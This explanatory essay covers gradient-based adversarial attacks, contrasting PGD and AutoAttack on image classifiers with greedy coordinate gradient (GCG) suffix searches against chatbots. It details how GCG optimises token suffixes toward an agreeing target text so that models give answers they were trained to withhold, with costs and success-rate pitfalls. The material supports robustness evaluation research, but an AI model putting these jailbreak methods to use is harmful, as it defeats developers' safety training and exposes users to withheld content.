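# Why gradient-based attacks are harder and costlier over discrete tokens

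## What an attack searches for and how its strength is measured

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for an input that makes the model go wrong, such as a photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels as a toaster, or a string of text after which a chatbot gives an answer its developers trained it to withhold. In 2013, two research groups independently found that an attacker can run this search on a neural network by following gradients, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025). The method suits images because a pixel's brightness is a number that can change by a tiny amount. Text can't change this way, since a writer can only swap a word for another or leave it alone, and NIST lists this discreteness among the main challenges for attacks on language systems. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable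 Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, largely blame it for the long run of failures of earlier automatic searches against chatbots.

### Models, losses and gradients

A trained neural network is a mathematical function with fixed internal numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each label. A language model takes text and returns a probability for every word piece that could come next.

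To search, an attacker needs a score. The loss is a single number, computed from the model's output, that goes down as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if the attacker nudged that value and left the others alone. Written ∇f(x) for a loss f at an input x, it allows a prediction about nearby inputs:

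f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + d·∇f(x)

Here d is the move, and the dot means multiplying each entry of d by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products. This first-order estimate uses the gradient only at the starting point, so it is good for short moves but can be badly wrong for long ones. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the gradient is 2. For a move of −0.01, the estimate is 0.98 and the true value is 0.9801. For a move of −3, the estimate is −5 and the true value is 4, so the estimate predicts a large decrease when f actually rises from 1 to 4.

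Computing f(x) takes a forward pass, which runs the input through the network's operations. A backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse, applying the chain rule at each one, and produces the whole gradient. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the gradient this way takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, always below 6 and typically 2 to 3, however many inputs there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle". In the survey's timing test on a function of 50 variables, the reverse method took about twice as long as the function, while estimating the gradient by nudging the variables one by one took almost 29 times as long. The reverse method needs extra memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, unless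 the computer recomputes them.

Compute for language models is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one addition or multiplication of real numbers. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count a forward pass as 2 × parameters × number of tokens, and a backward pass as twice that. Processing 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 trillion FLOPs for the forward pass and 3.2 trillion for the backward pass.

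### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies have about 30,000 to 150,000 entries.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: milk, tea, coffee and rain. The one-hot vector for tea is (0, 1, 0, 0), with one entry per token, 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. The model also has a table with one row of real numbers per token, and the row for tea is the embedding of tea. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table picks out that row. Everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic on real numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding. Because the lookup is itself a multiplication, the loss also has a gradient with respect to the entries of the one-hot vector.

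One can't differentiate with respect to the choice of token, because a derivative describes what happens as a change shrinks towards zero, and a switch from "tea" to "coffee" can't be made smaller. Numbering the tokens doesn't help, since the order of the vocabulary is arbitrary and token 3 isn't slightly more than token 2. The model gives a definite output for the vector (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), an equal mix of two tokens, but no text that a user could type corresponds to it.

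The attacker can apply the first-order estimate to a token swap. Replacing tea with coffee adds d = (0, −1, 1, 0) to the one-hot vector, so the predicted change in the loss is the gradient's entry for coffee minus its entry for tea. Zou and colleagues use the gradient this way, as a linear approximation to the effect of a replacement. For a stretch of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, one backward pass gives predictions for about 600,000 single swaps, while checking each swap exactly would take about 600,000 forward passes. The predictions may be inaccurate, though, because d covers the whole distance from one token to another and the gradient is computed only at the starting token. The estimate for x² went wrong above for the same reason.

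### The inputs an attacker may use

An attack must limit which inputs are allowed, because replacing the photograph of the cat with one of a toaster would show nothing about the classifier's robustness. The feasible set contains all the inputs the attacker may use, and the attack searches this set for the x that minimises f(x). For images, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a common choice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in which no pixel may differ from the original by more than a small amount ε. They write the attacker's aim as maximising the classifier's loss on the correct label, which is equivalent to minimising the negative of that loss.

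Failures can be rare, so an attack minimises instead of just trying many inputs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a determined adversary doesn't pick inputs at random.

In attacks on text, the attacker typically leaves a request unchanged and adds a fixed number of tokens they choose. The feasible set is therefore finite but far too large to list. Twenty free positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ combinations. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) ask evaluators to state how many tokens the attacker may change, where those tokens sit in the input, and what developer instructions come before the input, because small differences in these settings can shift the results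 considerably.

A gradient step is computed without regard to the feasible set and will often land outside it. Projection moves such a point to the nearest point inside. For images with a limit on each pixel, this only requires clipping any value outside its allowed range. For tokens, projection replaces the embedding that the gradient step produced with the nearest row of the embedding table. If embeddings were single numbers, with tea at 0 and coffee at 1, a step from tea to 0.3 would project back to tea, undoing the step. A step to 0.6 would project to coffee, which may have a lower loss than tea or a much higher one. Schwinn and colleagues also tried omitting the projection and got embeddings that match no word. Those work only for someone who runs the model on their own machine and can insert the embeddings directly.

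Attacks on language models usually minimise what *Claudini* (2026), a project in which an AI agent designs token attacks, calls the token-forcing loss. The attacker picks a target text with tokens t₁, t₂, …, and the loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to that text after the input x, or L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁). If the target is "Good morning" and the model gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. It falls towards zero as both probabilities approach 1.

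### Who can compute the gradient

A backward pass runs through the model's weights, so only an attacker who has them can run one. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system white-box. It divides black-box attackers, who can only send queries, into score-based attackers, who see the model's probabilities or similar numbers, and decision-based attackers, who see only the final output. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

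Black-box attackers can estimate a gradient from many queries if the model returns scores. They can also run a white-box attack on a different model whose weights are public and hope that the result carries over to the target. NIST calls this transferability.

Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a defence assume the attacker knows everything about how it works, following a rule from cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. They argue that a model robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, while the reverse doesn't hold. This is true of actual robustness, but a model that survived one particular white-box attack may still fail against a person typing questions into it.

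### Counting successes

The most common measure of an attack's strength is the attack success rate, the share of test cases where the attack produces the intended behaviour. Success is easy to define in image classification, because the label either changed or it didn't. With chatbots, someone has to judge whether the answer counts as a success, and judges disagree.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, attacked two open models with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a token search that shortlists swaps by gradient and keeps the best of a sample. They then scored the same outputs with eight automatic judges. On the 520 answers from Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to a human reader. Those two judges also differed on which model was more vulnerable. Part of the gap came from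 definitions, since the stricter judge didn't count made-up news stories that the human had counted. Part came from errors, such as the other judge flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one of the paper's researchers, so they are only a reference point, but a fourfold difference between judges is large when the rates are this low.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name misleads, because the rate counts goals that the attacker reached and not attacks that worked. An attacker who tries K times and needs one success will reach the goal with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance per try. With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. The 392 is a real figure. An earlier study had reported 89% for a method that sampled 392 answers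 per request and picked the best, against 31% for GCG, which got a single answer per request, and had concluded that the sampling method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues then took a supposedly safe model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and sent it 160 plain requests with no attack at all, 50 times each at a very random setting. They scored 83%. (Many of those requests were fairly innocuous to begin with, as they point out themselves.)

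### Counting compute

A success rate therefore means little unless we also know how much effort the attack took. Queries and steps are poor measures of effort, because one step of one method may take a hundred times as much computation as one step of another. A FLOP budget, the total number of floating-point operations an attack may use, puts different methods on one scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer it to running time, which depends on the hardware and on how the work is batched. They plot the success rate against the average FLOPs used, and find the amount of computation at which the attack has succeeded on half the test cases.

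One study compared three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model: GCG, a method in which a second language model rewrites the request, and a method that inserts the request into ready-made templates. After ten steps, GCG had a success rate of 73%, rewriting 97% and templates 94%. To reach a 50% success rate, GCG needed about 400 trillion FLOPs, rewriting 39 trillion and templates 23 trillion. Rewriting therefore took 1.7 times as much compute as templates, despite a similar success rate, and GCG took about 17 times as much. Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, though, which gets 500 in the study with 392 samples, so the 73% shouldn't be taken as its ceiling. FLOPs also leave out memory, which a backward pass uses heavily.

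Researchers who want to compare token searches, rather than measure a model's safety, can skip the judge. *Claudini* compares methods by the token-forcing loss they reach with the same FLOP budget and number of free tokens, and the software framework *TROPT* (2026) ranks them by the best loss each reaches.

### What a failed search shows

A successful attack is easy to check. Anyone with the model can confirm that the input belongs to the feasible set, run it and look at the output. If the output is what the attacker claimed, the model is vulnerable, even if other attacks failed.

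When an attack fails, either no adversarial input exists or the attack was too weak to find one. Ruling out the second explanation would require covering every possible attack, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". A failed run shows only that this search, with this budget, found nothing. How strongly this supports a claim of robustness depends on the method's search power, the probability that it finds a successful input when one exists, which few evaluations report. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) re-examined thirteen published defences for image classifiers, altering each model so that an adversarial input was certain to exist. In eleven cases, the original evaluation failed the paper's test.

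Carlini and colleagues describe how a defence that spoils the gradient can stop a gradient-based attack while leaving just as many adversarial inputs as before. Discrete tokens have a similar effect on language models with no defence, so a low success rate for a gradient search over tokens may reflect the difficulty of the search more than any strength in the model. There was good reason to suspect this in early 2025, when *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of research into attacks and defences, noted that people writing prompts by hand were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

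## Projected gradient descent on an image classifier

Gradient search works well on image classifiers, and the usual attack on them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step and projects the result back onto the feasible set. Most later work starts from the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

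The attack first adds a random amount between −8 and 8 to every value. It then computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on the correct label, moves each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, clips any value that has left its allowed range, and repeats. (This attacker wants the loss to go up, while the token-forcing attacks above want theirs to go down.) In symbols, each step is:

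x ← clip(x + 2 · sign(∇L(x)))

The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1, discarding its size. The size isn't needed because the limit applies to each value separately. If no value may move by more than 2, the first-order estimate is largest when every value moves the full 2 in the direction of its own gradient entry, however small the entry is. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker can restart from a new random point and keep the best result.

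### One step on three pixels

Take three of the 3,072 values partway through an attack.

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 200 | 3 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 192 to 208 | 0 to 11 |
| Current | 107 | 195 | 1 |
| Gradient entry | 0.03 | −0.001 | −0.02 |
| After the step | 109 | 193 | −1 |
| After clipping | 108 | 193 | 0 |

The step takes A one level past its limit and C below black, so clipping returns A to its limit and C to black. The remaining changes are +1, −2 and −1, and the first-order estimate of the rise in the loss is 0.03 + 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.052. No other allowed change of up to 2 levels per value has a higher estimate.

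Clipping each value to its allowed interval gives exactly the nearest allowed image. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per value, and the limits on one value don't depend on the others, so the attacker can minimise each term separately. If a value is outside its interval, the nearest allowed value is the closer end. Clipping takes two comparisons per value, or about 6,000 for the whole photograph, whereas a single layer of the kind in Mądry's larger network, with 160 channels in and 160 out at full image size, takes about 236 million multiplications.

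### Accuracies, restarts and cost

Evaluators of image classifiers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. A normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier has almost no robust accuracy. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports 95.01% accuracy on clean images and 4.20% under attack for one such model.

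Mądry and colleagues used PGD to make a model more robust through adversarial training, which attacks each training image, here with 7 steps, and trains the network to label the attacked version correctly. The resulting model correctly labelled 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% after a single large gradient step, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps. The 20-step attack therefore made the model mislabel about 48% of the images it had originally labelled correctly.

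The attack is also weaker when the gradient comes from a model other than the target. When the attacker computed the 7 steps on a separately trained copy of the network and transferred the images, the target's accuracy was 64.2%. With a normally trained network as the source, it was 86.0%, so the attack had almost no effect.

Twenty steps take 20 gradients per image, or 200,000 for the 10,000 test images. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the attack on one image takes as much compute as 60 forward passes.

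A search from one starting point can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took several test images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region. There seem to be many adversarial images of roughly equal strength, so an attacker who finds one gains little by looking for another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they noted that isolated higher maxima could exist.

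The conjecture has held up fairly well on CIFAR-10. The group published a model and listed its accuracy under attack as 47.04% on a page called *cifar10 challenge* (2017). Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) reports that a much heavier set of attacks lowered this to 44.04%. Restarts and extra steps mattered more on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where Mądry's own model kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps but 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Croce and Hein also found that random search, which uses no gradient, reduced that model's accuracy to 88.56%, while their gradient attacks reduced it only to 90.57%. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but clustered results from one method evidently don't show that the method has found the worst input.

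### Rounding to stored pixels

PGD treats pixel values as real numbers, but an image file stores them as integers from 0 to 255. Pixels are therefore discrete, like tokens, and saving the image requires rounding a value of 107.4 to 107 or 108.

Rounding hardly matters with a limit of 8 levels. The attack can move each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 levels in the direction that raises the loss. If every gradient entry has the same size g, the first-order estimate of the total effect is up to 8 × 3,072 × g, or about 24,600g. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, and if the direction of rounding is unrelated to the gradient, most of the effects cancel. Their sum is typically around 16g, about 1,500 times smaller than the attack's maximum effect.

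An attacker can also avoid rounding by starting from whole levels and taking steps of whole levels. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested one such attack, essentially PGD without the random start. Its success rate was 100% both before and after conversion to a stored image. The success rate of a one-step attack with a limit of about 76 levels fell from 98.61% to 98.58% after conversion.

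Rounding does matter when the attack looks for the smallest change that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents attacks of this kind. On ImageNet photographs, one of them made the classifier output a randomly chosen label with an average Euclidean distance of 0.96, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Each photograph had 268,203 values in their setup, so the change, if spread evenly, is about 0.47 of a level per value, and rounding undoes any change smaller than half a level. In the tests by Bu and colleagues, conversion cut the success rate of this attack from 100% to 10%, and that of DeepFool, another attack that seeks small changes, from 100% to 23%. Of the 20 tools they tried, 14 lost some successes and 8 lost more than half.

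Carlini and Wagner had noticed this problem and found a way to repair it. They rounded the image and, if the attack no longer worked, searched nearby whole-level images by changing one value at a time. This repair never failed in their experiments. The 10% appears to be measured after conversion alone, without any repair, so the two results are compatible. They could also make the classifier give an ImageNet photograph any label they chose by altering only the lowest bit of each value, the smallest change that a stored image allows. Adversarial images therefore exist among whole-level images too, and an attacker can reach them from a real-valued solution because the nearest whole-level images are so close.

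So discreteness alone can't explain why text is hard. Suppose image files allowed only four brightness levels, 0, 85, 170 and 255. A limit of 8 would then permit no change, and an attacker with a looser limit would have to rely on a first-order estimate for a change of 85. But the levels would still be in order, so a positive gradient entry would mean "brighter" and leave one next level to try.

With tokens, the attacker loses the short steps that pixels allow and the projection that takes little compute. The gradient gives a direction in an embedding space that often has thousands of dimensions, and there may be no token near that direction. An attacker with twenty free positions makes twenty large changes, so the gradient's errors have less chance to average out than they do over an image's 3,072 small changes. Some attacks on text relax tokens into mixtures to recover both advantages.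 These differences also make it worth measuring separately how well the gradient ranks moves in each setting.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Even with pixels, a gradient attack can fail on a model for which many adversarial images exist. Defensive distillation was an early example. The defender trains the classifier with its logits (raw output scores) divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division when the model is in use. Earlier attacks succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones.

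Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to gradients that round to zero. During training the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division. Without the division, the probability of the chosen label is so close to 1 that the gradient of the standard loss is too small for a 32-bit number. PGD can't change the image when the gradient is zero. An attack that used a loss based directly on the logits succeeded on every image, with changes only slightly larger than those needed for an undefended network.

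Spoiling a gradient in this way is usually called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that survived.

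One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, deliberately made pixels discrete. It replaced each brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 1 became six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps as brightness crosses each threshold and stays flat in between, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is useless. Together with adversarial training, the defence seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit.

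Athalye and colleagues ran the forward pass unchanged but treated each jump as a smooth ramp in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of a model with adversarial training and no encoding. The substitution works because neighbouring brightness levels have codes that differ in one digit, so a ramp is a fair approximation of the step between them. The one-hot vectors of words such as "tea" and "coffee" have no such relation.

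In the defence's own evaluation, images made on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access had cut it only to 80%. Full access should never make an attack weaker, so the full-access search had clearly been poor. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a poor search. For example, one gradient step may beat many, or random guessing may find adversarial images that gradient search misses. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, since it can replace the picture entirely, so if it fails, the attack is at fault.

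Defences that use randomness hide the gradient in another way. One resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classification. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack and dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

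### AutoAttack

Finding these failures had taken a lot of work, because someone had to study each defence and build an attack for it. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. They began with PGD, which requires choosing a step size and uses a loss that can vanish.

Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the limit, or 16 levels when the limit is 8. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continues from the best point so far. For the vanishing gradient they designed a loss that doesn't change when a model multiplies all its logits by a constant. While the image is still correctly classified, it is

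−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits. With logits of 10, 8 and 4, this is −2/6, or about −0.33, and with logits of 1000, 800 and 400 it is still −0.33. The standard loss would have a gradient of zero in the second case, for the same reason that it did under defensive distillation.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses, then FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. An image that survives them all takes at least 1,900 gradients, 95 times as many as Mądry's 20-step attack, and 5,000 further forward passes.

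Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models whose outputs don't involve randomness. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The remaining model's result differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image.

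The individual attacks gave very different results. One defence had a reported accuracy of 31.4%. Under Auto-PGD, its robust accuracy was 89.48% with the standard loss and 0.00% with the new loss. Both searches used gradients and started from the same images, so the difference came from the choice of loss. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and said explicitly that it isn't the ultimate attack. A defence can still defeat all four components, so evaluators also need adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

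### Image evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the default test of robustness for image classifiers. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Researchers can therefore compare defences using the same test with fixed settings.

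Robust models have improved, but they still lose accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that RobustBench hides this loss by listing only robust models. It adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that the newest robust models have narrowed the gap, though it remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred classes.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that testing at one fixed limit can make a failed attack look like real robustness, and gives evidence that the results of such tests are brittle. It uses attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, so the evaluator can plot accuracy across a range of limits. If accuracy levels off well above zero as the limit grows, that suggests a weak attack, by the same reasoning that Athalye and colleagues applied to unlimited changes.

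Compute also limits attacks on image classifiers, because the most robust networks are large and each gradient through them takes a lot of compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a 94-layer network as first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. Citing limited computing resources, the study tested on a quarter of the images and used 40 attack steps instead of the standard 100. It also left out the FAB attack, which it described as much weaker than the others and no threat to the models under test.

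## Greedy coordinate gradient on a suffix of twenty tokens

Because tokens can't be changed by small amounts, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known automatic attack on language models, uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to test. It builds on three earlier search methods, one of which wasn't designed as an attack.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The attack predicts the effect of every possible character replacement from one forward and one backward pass, using the same estimate we used above for the swap of tea for coffee. Checking every replacement exactly in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take almost 14,000 forward passes.

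HotFlip makes several changes in a row using a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts, computes a new gradient for each, and extends them by another change. It scores each text by adding up the predicted changes in loss, without computing the exact loss. The attack made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong topic for more than 90% of the articles. Whole words were harder to replace without changing the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

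Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text unchanged and searched for a few extra tokens that an attacker could attach to any input. They also added an exact check, using the gradient to shortlist the k most promising tokens for a position and then measuring each candidate's actual loss on a batch of inputs. Three extra words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried projected gradient descent, rounding to the nearest token, and found that it converged more slowly.

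In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a similar search to find out what language models know. They turned a task into a sentence with a blank and searched for extra tokens that made the model fill the blank correctly. On film reviews, the prompts they found gave RoBERTa 91% accuracy, against 85% for a prompt they wrote by hand. Each step of the search shortlists k tokens for one position, runs k forward passes and keeps the best token.

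GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, has the same two stages but draws its candidates from every position at once. A coordinate is one position in the added text, and the search is greedy because it takes the best option it has just tried. Zou and colleagues call the difference from AutoPrompt seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it mattered. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that only a few positions have a useful replacement at any moment. If 2 of 20 positions do, AutoPrompt picks one of them in a tenth of its steps, while GCG, with 512 candidates per step, tries about 51 replacements at those two positions in every step.

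The attack adds a suffix (a run of tokens after the user's request) and adjusts it to lower the token-forcing loss on an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help. This target suits chatbots because a model that has started to comply usually continues.

### One step of the search

Each step of GCG begins with a forward and a backward pass on the current suffix. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, this gives 640,000 gradient entries, one for each token at each position. At each position, GCG shortlists the k tokens with the lowest entries, which are the substitutions with the lowest predicted loss. It then builds B candidate suffixes, each by replacing the token at a random position with a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all B candidates to compute their exact losses, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

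This example uses the four-token vocabulary from before (milk, tea, coffee and rain) and invented numbers. The suffix is "tea rain", the target text is "Good morning" and the current loss is 3.0. With k = 2, the shortlist has two tokens for each of the two positions, and with B = 3, the search tries three of those four swaps.

| Swap | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| tea → milk | 1.9 | 3.4 |
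| tea → coffee | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| rain → tea | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| rain → milk | 2.8 | not tried |

The new suffix is "coffee rain". The gradient had ranked that swap third of the four, and the swap it ranked first would have raised the loss. GCG samples uniformly from the shortlist, ignoring its order. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, found that the gradient's ranking has almost no correlation with the ranking by actual loss. According to *TAO-Attack* (2026), this is partly because the gradient's ranking favours distant tokens.

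At each step, the published algorithm replaces the current suffix with the best candidate, even if that candidate has a higher loss, so the loss can rise during the search.

### Counting the search

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. Llama 2, one of the models they attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
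| Single swaps from one suffix | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlist | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Forward passes on candidates | 512 × 500 | 256,000 |
| Possible suffixes | 32,000²⁰ | about 10⁹⁰ |

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to discard more than 99% of the single-token swaps, then runs the model on a tenth of the rest. Over a whole run, it evaluates at most 256,000 of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. The actual number is somewhat lower, since about 6% of the evaluations repeat a suffix already tried, as Li and colleagues found. Implementations also commonly restrict the search to ASCII tokens, which makes the feasible set smaller.

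The 20-gradient attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph took as much compute as about 60 forward passes. Counted the same way, GCG's 500 gradients and 256,000 additional forward passes are equivalent to 257,500 forward passes, about 4,300 times as many. Even AutoAttack takes only about 10,700, a twenty-fourth of GCG's total. Computing gradients accounts for 0.6% of GCG's compute, and nearly all the rest goes to checking candidates.

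The attacker also makes fewer changes with that compute. Twenty steps of PGD can change all 3,072 pixel values 20 times, while 500 steps of GCG replace at most 500 tokens, or an average of 25 per suffix position.

Checking fewer candidates per step makes GCG much faster but somewhat less successful. On Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues measured 49 minutes per run and a 65.5% success rate with 512 candidates per step, compared with 7 minutes and 58.2% with 64.

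### Why one token changes at a time

PGD can change every pixel in the same step because the changes are small enough for the first-order estimate to be accurate. For tokens, the estimate is already doubtful for a single swap, and adding the estimates for several swaps also ignores how the swaps affect one another. A language model processes each token in context, so a word that lowers the loss next to "tea" may raise it next to "rain".

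Changing several tokens at once also makes a failure hard to interpret. If the attacker makes five swaps and the loss rises, one forward pass doesn't show which swaps raised it. With one swap per candidate, each forward pass measures the effect of that swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues applied many flips after a single backward pass when they needed to generate examples quickly for adversarial training. They returned to the step-by-step beam search for testing and described it as strictly stronger. It still succeeded on 69% of texts against the model they had trained on the faster attack, compared with 98% against the original model.

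A GCG variant called I-GCG updates several positions at once. In tests by Li and colleagues, it had a higher attack success rate than GCG on Llama 2 7B (89.6% vs. 58.2%) but a lower one on Llama 3.1 8B (56.1% vs. 64.5%). I-GCG also changes the target text and the starting suffix, so these figures don't isolate the effect of updating several positions at once.

### Getting stuck

A suffix is a local minimum for a single-swap search if no single replacement lowers the loss, even though changing several tokens at once would. Suppose the target text is "is a famous American city" and the attacker controls the two words before it. "Los Angeles" might give a loss of 1.5 and "New York" a loss of 0.8. To get from the first to the second, the search has to pass through "New Angeles" or "Los York", and either might have a loss of 4. Changing both words at once would avoid the problem, but 20 positions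 and 32,000 tokens allow about 195 billion pairs of swaps. Trying them all would take as many forward passes as 760,000 full GCG runs.

GCG can also stall when a good swap exists, because the shortlist or the random sample may not include it. To confirm a true local minimum, the attacker would have to evaluate all 640,000 single swaps, which takes two and a half times as many forward passes as the entire run. So when the loss stops falling, the attacker doesn't know whether the suffix has no better neighbour or the search has missed one. In the longest experiment by Zou and colleagues, which optimised one suffix against four models, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and flattened in the second.

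*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) blames the strictly greedy choice, which ties the search to local gradient information. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They modified GCG to prefer nearby tokens, to sample more often from the top of the shortlist, and to record every suffix it tried so that it never repeated one. The full version scored 66.0% on Llama 2 7B, against 58.2% for ordinary GCG, but only 42.2% without the record, presumably because a greedier search spends more of its time retrying suffixes.

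Accepting the best candidate even when it raises the loss gives GCG some chance of escaping a local minimum, but it can also stop the search from settling. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) describes running GCG on a suffix of one token. The loss was very unstable and the search kept switching tokens, so the researchers recorded the tokens it chose most often instead of the last one. With a single position, every step replaces the whole suffix, so no part of it carries over to the next step. An attacker could instead try all 32,000 tokens, using an eighth of the compute of a full GCG run.

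The starting suffix matters too. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) covers attacks on models trained not to write the word "purple", a harmless target that is easy to check. GCG needed longer suffixes and more steps than usual, and sometimes a human-written starting text. For three of the models, it used suffixes of 100 to 300 tokens and ran for 500 to 3,000 steps. An evaluator who stopped at 20 tokens and 500 steps could have mistaken these models for robust ones.

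Each step also discards 511 of its 512 candidates, and some of them may be better attacks than the one it keeps. *AmpleGCG* (2024) describes a run for one request on Llama 2 7B Chat in which many suffixes with higher losses succeeded at each step, while some with low losses failed. In the failures, the loss on the first token of the target stayed high. For a target of ten tokens, a suffix that gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.99 has a total loss of about 2.4, while one that gives all ten a probability of 0.75 has a total loss of about 2.9. GCG keeps the first suffix, although the model then produces the intended first token only 10% of the time, compared with 75% for the second. If the model begins with a refusal instead, the high probabilities of the later tokens don't help.

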